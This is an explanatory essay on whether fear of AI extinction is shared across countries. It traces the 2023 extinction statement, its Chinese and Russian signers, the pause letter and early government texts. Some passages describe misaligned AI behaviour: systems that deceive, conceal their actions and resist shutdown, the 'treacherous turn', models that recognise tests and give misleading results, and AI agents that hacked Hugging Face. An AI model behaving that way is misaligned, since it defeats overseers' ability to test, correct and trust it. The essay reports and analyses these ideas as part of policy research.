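# Is concern about AI extinction shared across countries?

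## What it would mean for the concern to be shared

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could one day kill everyone. The best-known text about that fear is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, along with dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Hundreds of researchers, company heads and public figures signed it, including a few from China, Russia and other countries outside the West. Whether those few signatures mean that the concern is shared across countries depends on whose concern counts and how much a signature can prove.

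### What people fear, and why others doubt it

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of every human. It is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not extinction, so a person can fear catastrophe from AI and still find extinction far-fetched.

People who fear extinction from AI usually fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review from February 2026, gives three conditions for this. The system must be capable of undermining human control, tend to use that capability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. The tendency could come from misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that conflict with what its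 developers, its users or society intend. Such a system might produce false information, conceal what it does and resist shutdown. The standard scenario involves no malice. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to stay alive.

Many extinction scenarios involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Misuse, in which people use AI as a tool to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons, does not require AI that advanced. It fits more naturally under catastrophe than under extinction, because a weapon would have to reach everyone to end the species, but warnings often mention it together with loss of control. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a United Nations scientific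 panel on AI, said in a United Nations release (2026) that scientists cannot yet rule out a catastrophe caused by an AI system acting alone or by malicious people using one.

Other researchers of equal standing think the extinction story is wrong. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, says in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He was answering Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most prominent signers of the extinction statement. By Jordan's account, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce it in silicon, and can copy the result at will, and that the copies will pool what they learn until superintelligence emerges. Jordan finds none of those steps credible.

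Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that an organisation gives a system power over important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones, so a machine that took its orders as literally as the paperclip maker would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. The usual reply is that a capable system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI tools to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its probability is zero and that further research could settle the matter.

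Much therefore depends on whether tests before release reliably predict how a system will behave afterwards. The evidence on this point has moved against the doubters. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes leading systems as increasingly able to recognise a test and to produce misleading results in it. This weakens one safeguard but does not establish the other steps that would lead to extinction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still records that some experts find extinction plausible and others find it implausible.

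### Four groups that can disagree

"China is worried about AI" could be a claim about any of four groups: the individuals who have signed a statement, the AI research profession, the public, or the government. Most people in the profession have signed nothing. Pollsters try to measure the public's views, and the government's views show in its laws, spending and negotiating positions.

Events in the United States in the late summer of 2026 showed how far apart these groups can be. In July, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, resigned and wrote that employees at both companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance of that within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's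 *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the prospect did not worry him "at all", and he blamed the hacking on badly designed test environments. He also said that the public was terrified. Forlini agreed, but this was the impression of two people in a New York café, not a poll result. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management, which suggests he was treating it as corporate negligence rather than a threat to the species.

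Even within one group, "concerned" can mean several things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, in which 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

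A comparison between countries has to match similar groups, the Chinese public with the American public and the Chinese government with the US government. A handful of signers in Beijing and Moscow is enough to show that the concern exists in more than one country, but not that their colleagues, neighbours or rulers share it.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows that a named person accepted a particular text, but not what they meant by signing it. The names on the extinction statement are reliable, since the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signer by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

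Bruce Schneier, an American computer security expert, signed the statement, saw the headlines, and published a correction two days after the statement came out. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war among the things worth serious effort. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and resolved to stop signing group statements.

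Schneier is only one signer of the extinction statement, and nobody has asked all the signers what they had in mind. The closest study covers a different text, the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted 143 of the letter's early signers and heard from 37. A large majority of those 37 did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe, and almost none had much hope of a pause. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Most had signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The same motive probably applies to signers of the extinction statement, but the proportions may differ because the sample is small and the letter was longer,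 with more in it to dislike.

A signature also doesn't show how likely or how near the signer thinks extinction is. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if the company heads who signed believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. The company heads did not, and the three critics concluded that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance.

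The extinction statement also doesn't specify a policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building more powerful systems. Hinton and Bengio signed it too, and later backed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presented the 2025 statement as building on the center's own extinction statement, but a person could easily sign the extinction statement and reject the 2025 one.

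Signatures are also weak evidence of what other researchers think, because signers choose themselves. Researchers at large seem less alarmed than the best-known signers. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, a figure that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats. A missing signature is also weak evidence that someone is unconcerned. Some people don't sign because nobody asked them, because an employer or a government would object, or because they dislike the wording.

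### Why vague texts prove less

It is harder to infer what signers believe when a statement can be read in more ways. Suppose, for illustration, that half the AI professors in a country fear extinction from AI. If 90% of those who fear it and 60% of the others would sign a loosely worded statement, 60% of the signers would fear extinction, only slightly more than the 50% among all the professors. If only 50% of those who fear it and 5% of the others would sign a stricter statement, it would get far fewer signatures, but 91% of the signers would fear extinction.

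Organisers know that each added clause means fewer signatures, and they often have good reasons to prefer more signatures. CAIS wanted its sentence to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, so that others would find it easier to speak. Broad wording serves that purpose well, but it makes the signatures a poor measure of what the signatories believe.

Texts can also be specific about one thing and vague about another. The extinction statement names the danger plainly but leaves everything else open. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Chinese and Western figures launched together in September 2025, is clearer about what governments should do than about the danger. It asks them to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning behaviours or uses of AI that must never be allowed. But the dangers it lists range from engineered pandemics to mass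 unemployment, and the organisers decline to endorse any specific red line. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, signed it. A year later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, while saying that many of its risks are real. These positions are compatible, but it would be wrong to treat his signature as evidence that he expects imminent extinction.

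The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is more demanding. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. It calls for developers to prove that their systems will not cross the red lines, and for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A scientist who signs it accepts a real burden on the field, but fear of misuse alone could be reason enough to sign.

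### Kinds of talks and kinds of agreements

In official talks, which diplomats call Track I, participants speak for their governments, while in unofficial dialogue, or Track II, experts from different countries speak for themselves. Governments may follow Track II meetings, and sometimes encourage them, but are not bound by the results. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and called for red lines. Their call did not commit the Chinese or US government to anything.

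The United Nations runs one body for governments and one for individual experts, and people easily confuse them. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes the first, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that opened in Geneva in July 2026, where member states discuss how to manage the technology. The second is the scientific panel that the General Assembly created and Bengio co-chairs. Its 40 members include two from China, two from the United States, one from Russia and one from India, and their first report warns that risk management is falling so far behind AI's capabilities that catastrophe may follow. The report is not a Russian or Chinese government endorsement of that warning, because its disclaimer states that members serve in a personal capacity, that they need not endorse every point, and that the report does not represent any government's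 view.

When governments agree on something, the form of the agreement determines how far it binds them. In a declaration, states announce a common view or intention but take on no legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a promise to do something definite, often made by companies, and the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. A binding treaty creates obligations under international law for every state that joins. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" to replace reliance on corporate promises. They cite two precedents, neither of which is a treaty: an understanding between the United States and China that AI should not make decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and a position against mass surveillance adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

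Treaties also differ in strength. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy their stocks and admit international inspectors, while the Biological Weapons Convention is equally binding in law but has no inspectorate. A treaty's legal force is also a poor measure of how much governments fear extinction from AI. A government that thinks the risk is absurd might gladly ratify a ban on AI-designed pathogens, while one that fears losing control of AI might refuse every limit because it expects its rival to cheat.

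## Up to May 2023: early warnings and the extinction statement

Some Chinese researchers were considering machines smarter than people years before an American organisation asked for their signatures. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one and thought it might keep improving itself. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay from a newsletter on Chinese AI, Huang was mostly hopeful. He expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

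In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. They also discussed the "treacherous turn", an idea from Western writing on superintelligence, in which a system obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong. If that can happen, they reasoned, a system's good behaviour early in its development is weak evidence that it will be reliable later. Their remedies were less convincing. Logogram notes that they recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then call this extremely difficult a paragraph later. They admitted that Chinese universities and companies were paying more attention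 to developing AI than to the safety of AGI.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, worried more about systems already in use. At a conference in 2022 he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was referring to neural networks that behave unpredictably, not to the kind of loss of control that worries people who fear extinction, and he stressed the dangers of biased algorithms and deepfakes. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of current systems.

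Outsiders often wonder whether Chinese experts mean what they say in public. According to Logogram, these experts seldom contradict the Communist Party and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled its view. Some may talk about safety to look far-sighted. They are unlikely to be doing so to fool foreigners, because most of the statements are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to audiences in China that nobody promoted abroad. This argument is strongest for Huang's 2015 article, which he published well before talking about AI safety could get anyone invited to an international summit.

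*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces China's interest in the subject to "a small group of Chinese scientists" in the late 2010s.

### The Beijing AI Principles

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, got the long-term worry into a document with institutional backing. Zeng designs AI modelled on the human brain, and told TIME (2023) that he chose this career after a lecturer in his first AI course showed a Steven Spielberg film about a robot boy. He wanted "to build a robot that can love the human species".

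Zeng led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Most of the fifteen principles cover topics such as privacy, fairness, informed consent and jobs. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Another calls for cooperation across regions so that developers avoid a harmful race.

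Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed Beijing's AI ethical standards from the first day. So did an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

The principles are limited evidence of concern about extinction, because they don't mention it, they aren't binding, and a university could endorse all fifteen for the sake of the ones about privacy. Still, four years before the extinction statement, leading Chinese research institutions had endorsed a text that treats superintelligence as a real possibility with risks worth studying. Singer and colleagues report that in the same year Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on another set of principles, which included the idea that AI should be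 safe and controllable.

### What Putin said in 2017

The best-known early remark about AI from a Russian leader is about power. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin spoke to pupils in the Yaroslavl region, and the organisers expected more than a million children to watch online. The Kremlin's *[Putin at] National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gives his opening remarks, which are mostly advice on choosing a profession. He told the children that competition between countries is always strong and that Russia had to make new advances to keep its sovereignty.

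At the same event he called AI the future of all humankind, with "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He added that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

Some news outlets took this as an announcement that Russia meant to rule the world through AI. Meyer (2017) corrected them in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Putin also said that a monopoly over AI would be strongly undesirable, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share its know-how with the world as it shares its nuclear technology. Putin predicted that countries would fight future wars with drones.

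Meyer compared Putin's remark to the fears of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the businessman Elon Musk, who worried that the first developer of superintelligence might leave all competitors behind and gain enormous power, or lose that power to the machine. But Putin didn't say which threats he had in mind, and the only danger he described was domination by a single country or company. His remark is good evidence that he saw AI as a contest between states, but it gives hardly any reason to think he feared AI itself.

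### The pause letter

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

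The letter combined several fears in its questions about whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether to automate all the jobs, and whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, though few of the early signers came from the leading laboratories.

To cover all key actors, a pause would have had to include Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute offered the letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but its page lists no Chinese or Russian version. Some Chinese researchers signed anyway. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, records that Yi Zeng signed. Huang Tiejun also signed, although by 2025 he was saying that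 the better response was to speed up work on defences.

Two research centres that Zeng directs then put a questionnaire online to find out what other people in China thought, and 566 people had answered by 4 April. According to the centres' *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 27% supported the pause the letter proposed, and another 6% wanted a six-month pause in all research on large models. Some 31% were against a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect.

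Regulation was far more popular than the pause. When the centres asked whether every large AI model used in services to society should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance, 91% said yes. Even among people who worked on large models, 46% of whom opposed the pause, 81% said yes.

Supporters of a pause gave reasons ranging from unemployment to the destruction of the world. Some opponents thought large models were overrated and the fears therefore meaningless. Others said nobody would really stop, and one view was that the call for a pause was "just a show".

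These figures do not describe the Chinese public, because the respondents were willing to fill in a questionnaire from an AI ethics centre and 92% of them already knew about giant AI models. Of those who opposed the pause, 83% still wanted mandatory rules, so many of them were evidently concerned about AI but disliked the remedy. A refusal to sign therefore does not always mean a lack of concern. Most respondents (86%) also expected further work on large models to have a positive effect on society.

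### Why the extinction statement had one sentence

The Center for AI Safety avoided arguments over remedies by leaving them out of its statement. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the 22 words were meant to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and how to prevent them. He said that including "30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The pause letter, by contrast, had specified a length of time, a threshold and a role for governments, and a researcher could object to any of these.

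Hendrycks also wanted to correct the impression, which he said even people in AI held, that there were only "a handful of doomers". He said many of their colleagues were worried in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then went to the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. The center checks signers' identities to keep out impostors, but these checks don't show whether a signer has since changed their mind. Bruce Schneier was still on the list in October 2024, sixteen months after he published his correction.

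More than 350 people had signed by the time the center published the statement. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of Stability AI and Inflection AI, and two co-founders of xAI, Musk's AI company. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer and a senior vice president of Google signed as individuals.

The Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that no leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed. Yann LeCun, who then ran Meta's AI research, did not sign, although his fellow Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio headed the list. A research scientist and a director of marketing science at Meta did sign.

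No head of a large Chinese AI company signed either. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged to the league that endorsed the Beijing principles in 2019, but no signatory listed any of them as an employer.

### The signers from outside the West

Seven of the fifty names that the Center for AI Safety shows first belong to people with posts in China, Russia or Taiwan.

Ya-Qin Zhang, a professor and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a former president of Baidu, was the most senior Chinese academic among them. Xianyuan Zhan was an assistant professor at Tsinghua, and Jianyi Zhang was a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

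Yi Zeng had the clearest connection to government. He sat on the National Governance Committee of New Generation AI, a high-level body that, according to Singer and colleagues, helps shape China's AI policy. But he signed as a professor, not on behalf of the committee.

Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC, was a business executive rather than an AI scientist. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, was one of the few serving members of any government to sign. Taiwan has its own government, which Beijing does not recognise, so Tang's signature is not evidence of official opinion in mainland China.

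The Russian was Albert Efimov, listed as chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. But his 2022 CV on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists him as a vice president of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that is one of Russia's main AI developers. His department there had more than 300 researchers and engineers in nine laboratories, and a research budget of over a billion roubles. He also headed a department at a Moscow technical university and had founded a robotics centre at Skolkovo, the government's innovation park outside Moscow.

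Efimov probably understood well what he was signing. He had a doctorate in the philosophy of technology, had published on combat robots in 2016, and in 2021 co-wrote a book called *Artificial General Intelligence: Approaching the Supermind*. He signed an American text fifteen months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But he signed under the name of a scientific association rather than that of his bank, and nothing suggests that Sberbank or the Kremlin had approved the statement.

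More Chinese names appear further down the list, including a research director at the AI company SenseTime, a research scientist at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Hengjin Cai, a computer scientist at Wuhan University. Another is Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that brings Chinese and foreign experts together to discuss safety. A second Russian, Andrey Gavrilov, taught at Novosibirsk State Technical University. Anatolii Smirnov may be a third. He listed himself as president of an institute for global security but did not name its country.

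The three signers from India were a retired professor from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a professor in Bangalore, and Alakh Pandey, the founder of a large online tutoring company. Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal, also signed. Four of the six signers with posts in Africa worked at South African universities, and a fifth ran Google's research centre in Accra. Roughly eleven signers were from Latin America. Most were Brazilian, including a diplomat posted to San Francisco, and one was a former Mexican minister who was teaching in the United States. The only signers in the Middle East were three Israeli academics, and nobody gave a post in an Arab country or Iran.

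### What the count can show

The share of Chinese signers depends heavily on which names one counts. Sorting the Center for AI Safety's list of October 2024, which had about 690 names, by the posts that signers gave produces these figures:

| Place of the signer's post | Among the first 50 | In the full list | Share of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, or a Chinese company | 5 | 9 | 1.3% |
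| Russia | 1 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Taiwan | 1 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Japan | 0 | 8 | 1.2% |
| South Korea | 0 | 6 | 0.9% |
| India | 0 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Africa | 0 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Latin America | 0 | about 11 | 1.6% |
| Israel | 0 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Arab countries and Iran | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The seven names from China, Russia and Taiwan make up 14% of the first fifty, but the first fifty are not representative of all signers. The organisers chose the order of the names rather than listing them alphabetically or at random, and they put five of the seven in a row, in places 15 to 19. People with mainland Chinese posts or employers make up 10% of the first fifty and about 0.6% of everyone after that. The 14% therefore shows that the organisers had some prominent supporters outside the West and wanted readers to notice them.

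TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan and Yi Zeng, among the more than 370 people who had signed the statement at its launch. They made up 0.8% of the signers. Adding Jianyi Zhang and Graylin, who may have signed a little later, would raise the share to only 1.4%, and the full list gives almost the same result.

China employs far more than 1% of the world's AI researchers, so they were underrepresented among the signatories. Chinese researchers may have worried less than their Western colleagues. Many may never have seen the statement, which was in English and spread through personal contacts and American and British laboratories. They may also have thought it unwise to sign a foreign statement. The signature count doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that few Chinese researchers were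 concerned.

The rest of the list suggests that who signed depended heavily on contacts. Dozens of signers worked for Google DeepMind. At least seven listed a post at Duke University in North Carolina, more than in India and Russia combined, but this does not show that people at Duke are more worried about extinction than people in either country.

The list also lacks some of the people in China best known for worrying about AI. Huang Tiejun is not on it, though he had signed the pause letter two months earlier. Neither is Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, who later became one of the most outspoken people in the country about the danger. So the count is a poor guide to opinion, even among prominent Chinese scientists.

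The few Chinese signatures may have had more influence than their number suggests. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and read hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They conclude that the presence of high-level Chinese figures in such texts and meetings helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that came second to economic growth. They credit the extinction statement together with the international summit Britain held in November 2023, so it is hard to say how much the statement would have achieved if no government invitation had followed it.

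### Objections and replies in 2023

Critics answered within hours. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, an American research group, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the company heads were bluffing when they told the world to hold them back, and that this made their products sound powerful. He was milder in an email, writing that most of the signers meant well.

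The suspicion was reasonable in the case of the companies. Altman had called for regulation in the US Senate that month, and then threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe because he thought the European Union's planned AI law went too far. He soon softened the threat. But the suspicion doesn't explain why Hinton signed just after leaving Google, or why professors in Beijing, Novosibirsk and Johannesburg signed when they weren't selling American chatbots.

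Baker also complained that talk of a hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data. Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to look only at present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. That principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how a government with limited time should divide its attention, which was Baker's worry. The statement does favour attention to extinction, since it ranks extinction with nuclear war and omits bias.

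Readers in Beijing or Moscow had a further reason for suspicion, because the statement was plainly an American initiative. A San Francisco organisation wrote it, and the only opinion poll mentioned in its press release was of Americans. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers timed the release to coincide with a meeting of US and European officials in Sweden about trade and technology. A Chinese official could easily have seen the statement as an attempt by the leading companies and their governments to write rules for everyone else, or to slow down countries trying to catch up.

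Yi Zeng answered that suspicion on 4 June in *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. His International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance republished the essay as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). He wrote that the pause letter and the extinction statement were meant to find a way to keep AI development steady and healthy, not to impede it. He proposed a global AI safety committee with all countries as members, so that a few countries would not set the rules alone. Zeng was writing for a country whose leaders wanted growth from AI, and he presented safety as a condition for that growth.

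His account of the danger also differed from the usual Western one. Zeng thought existing AI was a more urgent threat to human survival than superintelligence, though he mentioned the long-term possibility that a superintelligence might regard people as people regard ants. He argued that existing AI was the more urgent threat because it was not intelligent. It had no understanding of life and death, so it could make a lethal mistake without recognising it, and people might not notice in time. He added that AI could inflame hatred between groups, that malicious people could exploit it, and that it could control autonomous weapons.

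Zeng partly agreed with the critics, since he too wanted attention paid to systems already in use. But he thought those systems could lead to extinction, while Baker was concerned about bias and exploitation. The weak point of Zeng's argument is that he didn't explain how an error by an unintelligent machine would harm everyone on Earth. Hinton and Zeng signed the same statement despite disagreeing about whether existing AI understands anything.

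In 2023 Zeng did not claim to speak for his profession. He wrote that "perhaps only a minority" had signed, but he expected the majority to join once a few people had stepped forward. He was still urging caution about superintelligence in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

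## July 2023 to February 2025: the first government texts

On 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI but adopted no text. Over the next nineteen months, governments endorsed several texts, and the four below matter most to the question of extinction.

| Text | United States | China | Russia | Gravest danger in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
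| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Absent | "Catastrophic" harm, deliberate or unintentional |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Absent | AI that evades human oversight; help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Biden–Xi agreement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party | Loss of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
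| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Did not sign | No catastrophic danger |

### The Security Council hears about extinction

Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, invited two experts to speak: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, the Chinese signer of the extinction statement. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng said he was giving a personal view and told the members that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". His reasons were largely those of his June essay, but he added that people had no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. He also said that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades.

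Zeng warned that AI used in negotiations between countries could amplify deception and distrust to the point of catastrophe. He wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. He also proposed a Council working group on near-term and long-term dangers, but no member took up the idea in the debate.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, thanked Zeng and spoke about control, but did not repeat the word "extinction". He said AI must not run away from people "like a wild horse" and governments should ensure "that risks beyond human control do not occur". He also said humankind needed "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the English version in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has "stop button" instead (*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023).

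Jeffrey DeLaurentis, who spoke for the United States, listed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, but did not mention losing control of AI. The Chinese government's speech that day was therefore closer to the fears behind the extinction statement than the American one. But Zhang's remark about a pause button was easy to make, and it took up half a sentence in a speech with five principles. He was at least as firm in criticizing developed countries that "maliciously obstruct" the technological progress of others. He meant mainly the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

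Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, did not respond to Zeng's point about extinction. He questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. He said the technology was at an early stage and a scientific discussion of its risks would probably take years. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace, and he read out its reply, which listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. He then called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and said that AI agreed with him, although the reply clearly contradicted him. In his view, the real danger came from the "unscrupulous champions of AI" in Western democracies. Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee the technology. Polyanskiy did say that developers should regularly assess the risks of AI, but nothing in his speech suggests that Russia was worried about human survival.

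Some smaller countries went further than the great powers. Ecuador's delegate asked how people could make sure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI. The United Nations press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, left out the "if" and reported that he had noted "credible evidence" of a real risk. Brazil's delegate preferred the General Assembly as a forum, since every country has a seat there, and thought it premature to treat a mostly civilian technology as a security problem.

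### Bletchley: catastrophe without extinction

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had quoted the extinction statement in a speech the week before. The declaration his government negotiated is milder. In its strongest sentence, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of the most advanced models.

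The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It does cover loss of control, which is how many people expect extinction to happen. It attributes substantial risks both to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signers also listed privacy, bias, fairness and deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A government can fear AI risks in those areas without believing that a machine will ever act on its own, so a minister who dismissed the idea of runaway AI could still have signed.

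Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand joined a year later.

Sunak had taken a political risk to get China's signature. Members of his party, including his predecessor Liz Truss, objected to inviting China, and he answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI.

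The declaration contains much of what Zhang had asked for in July. He had wanted each country to govern AI according to its "own national conditions", and the declaration says approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It also supports help for developing countries and a narrower digital divide, both of which he had wanted. It creates no inspections or limits and doesn't mention chips. China gave up very little by signing and gained a place among the countries that discuss the rules, so its signature is weak evidence of what it thought about catastrophe.

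China's role was also limited. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met company heads to discuss testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, all American allies or partners, but not China. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain had invited China only to the ministers' part of the summit.

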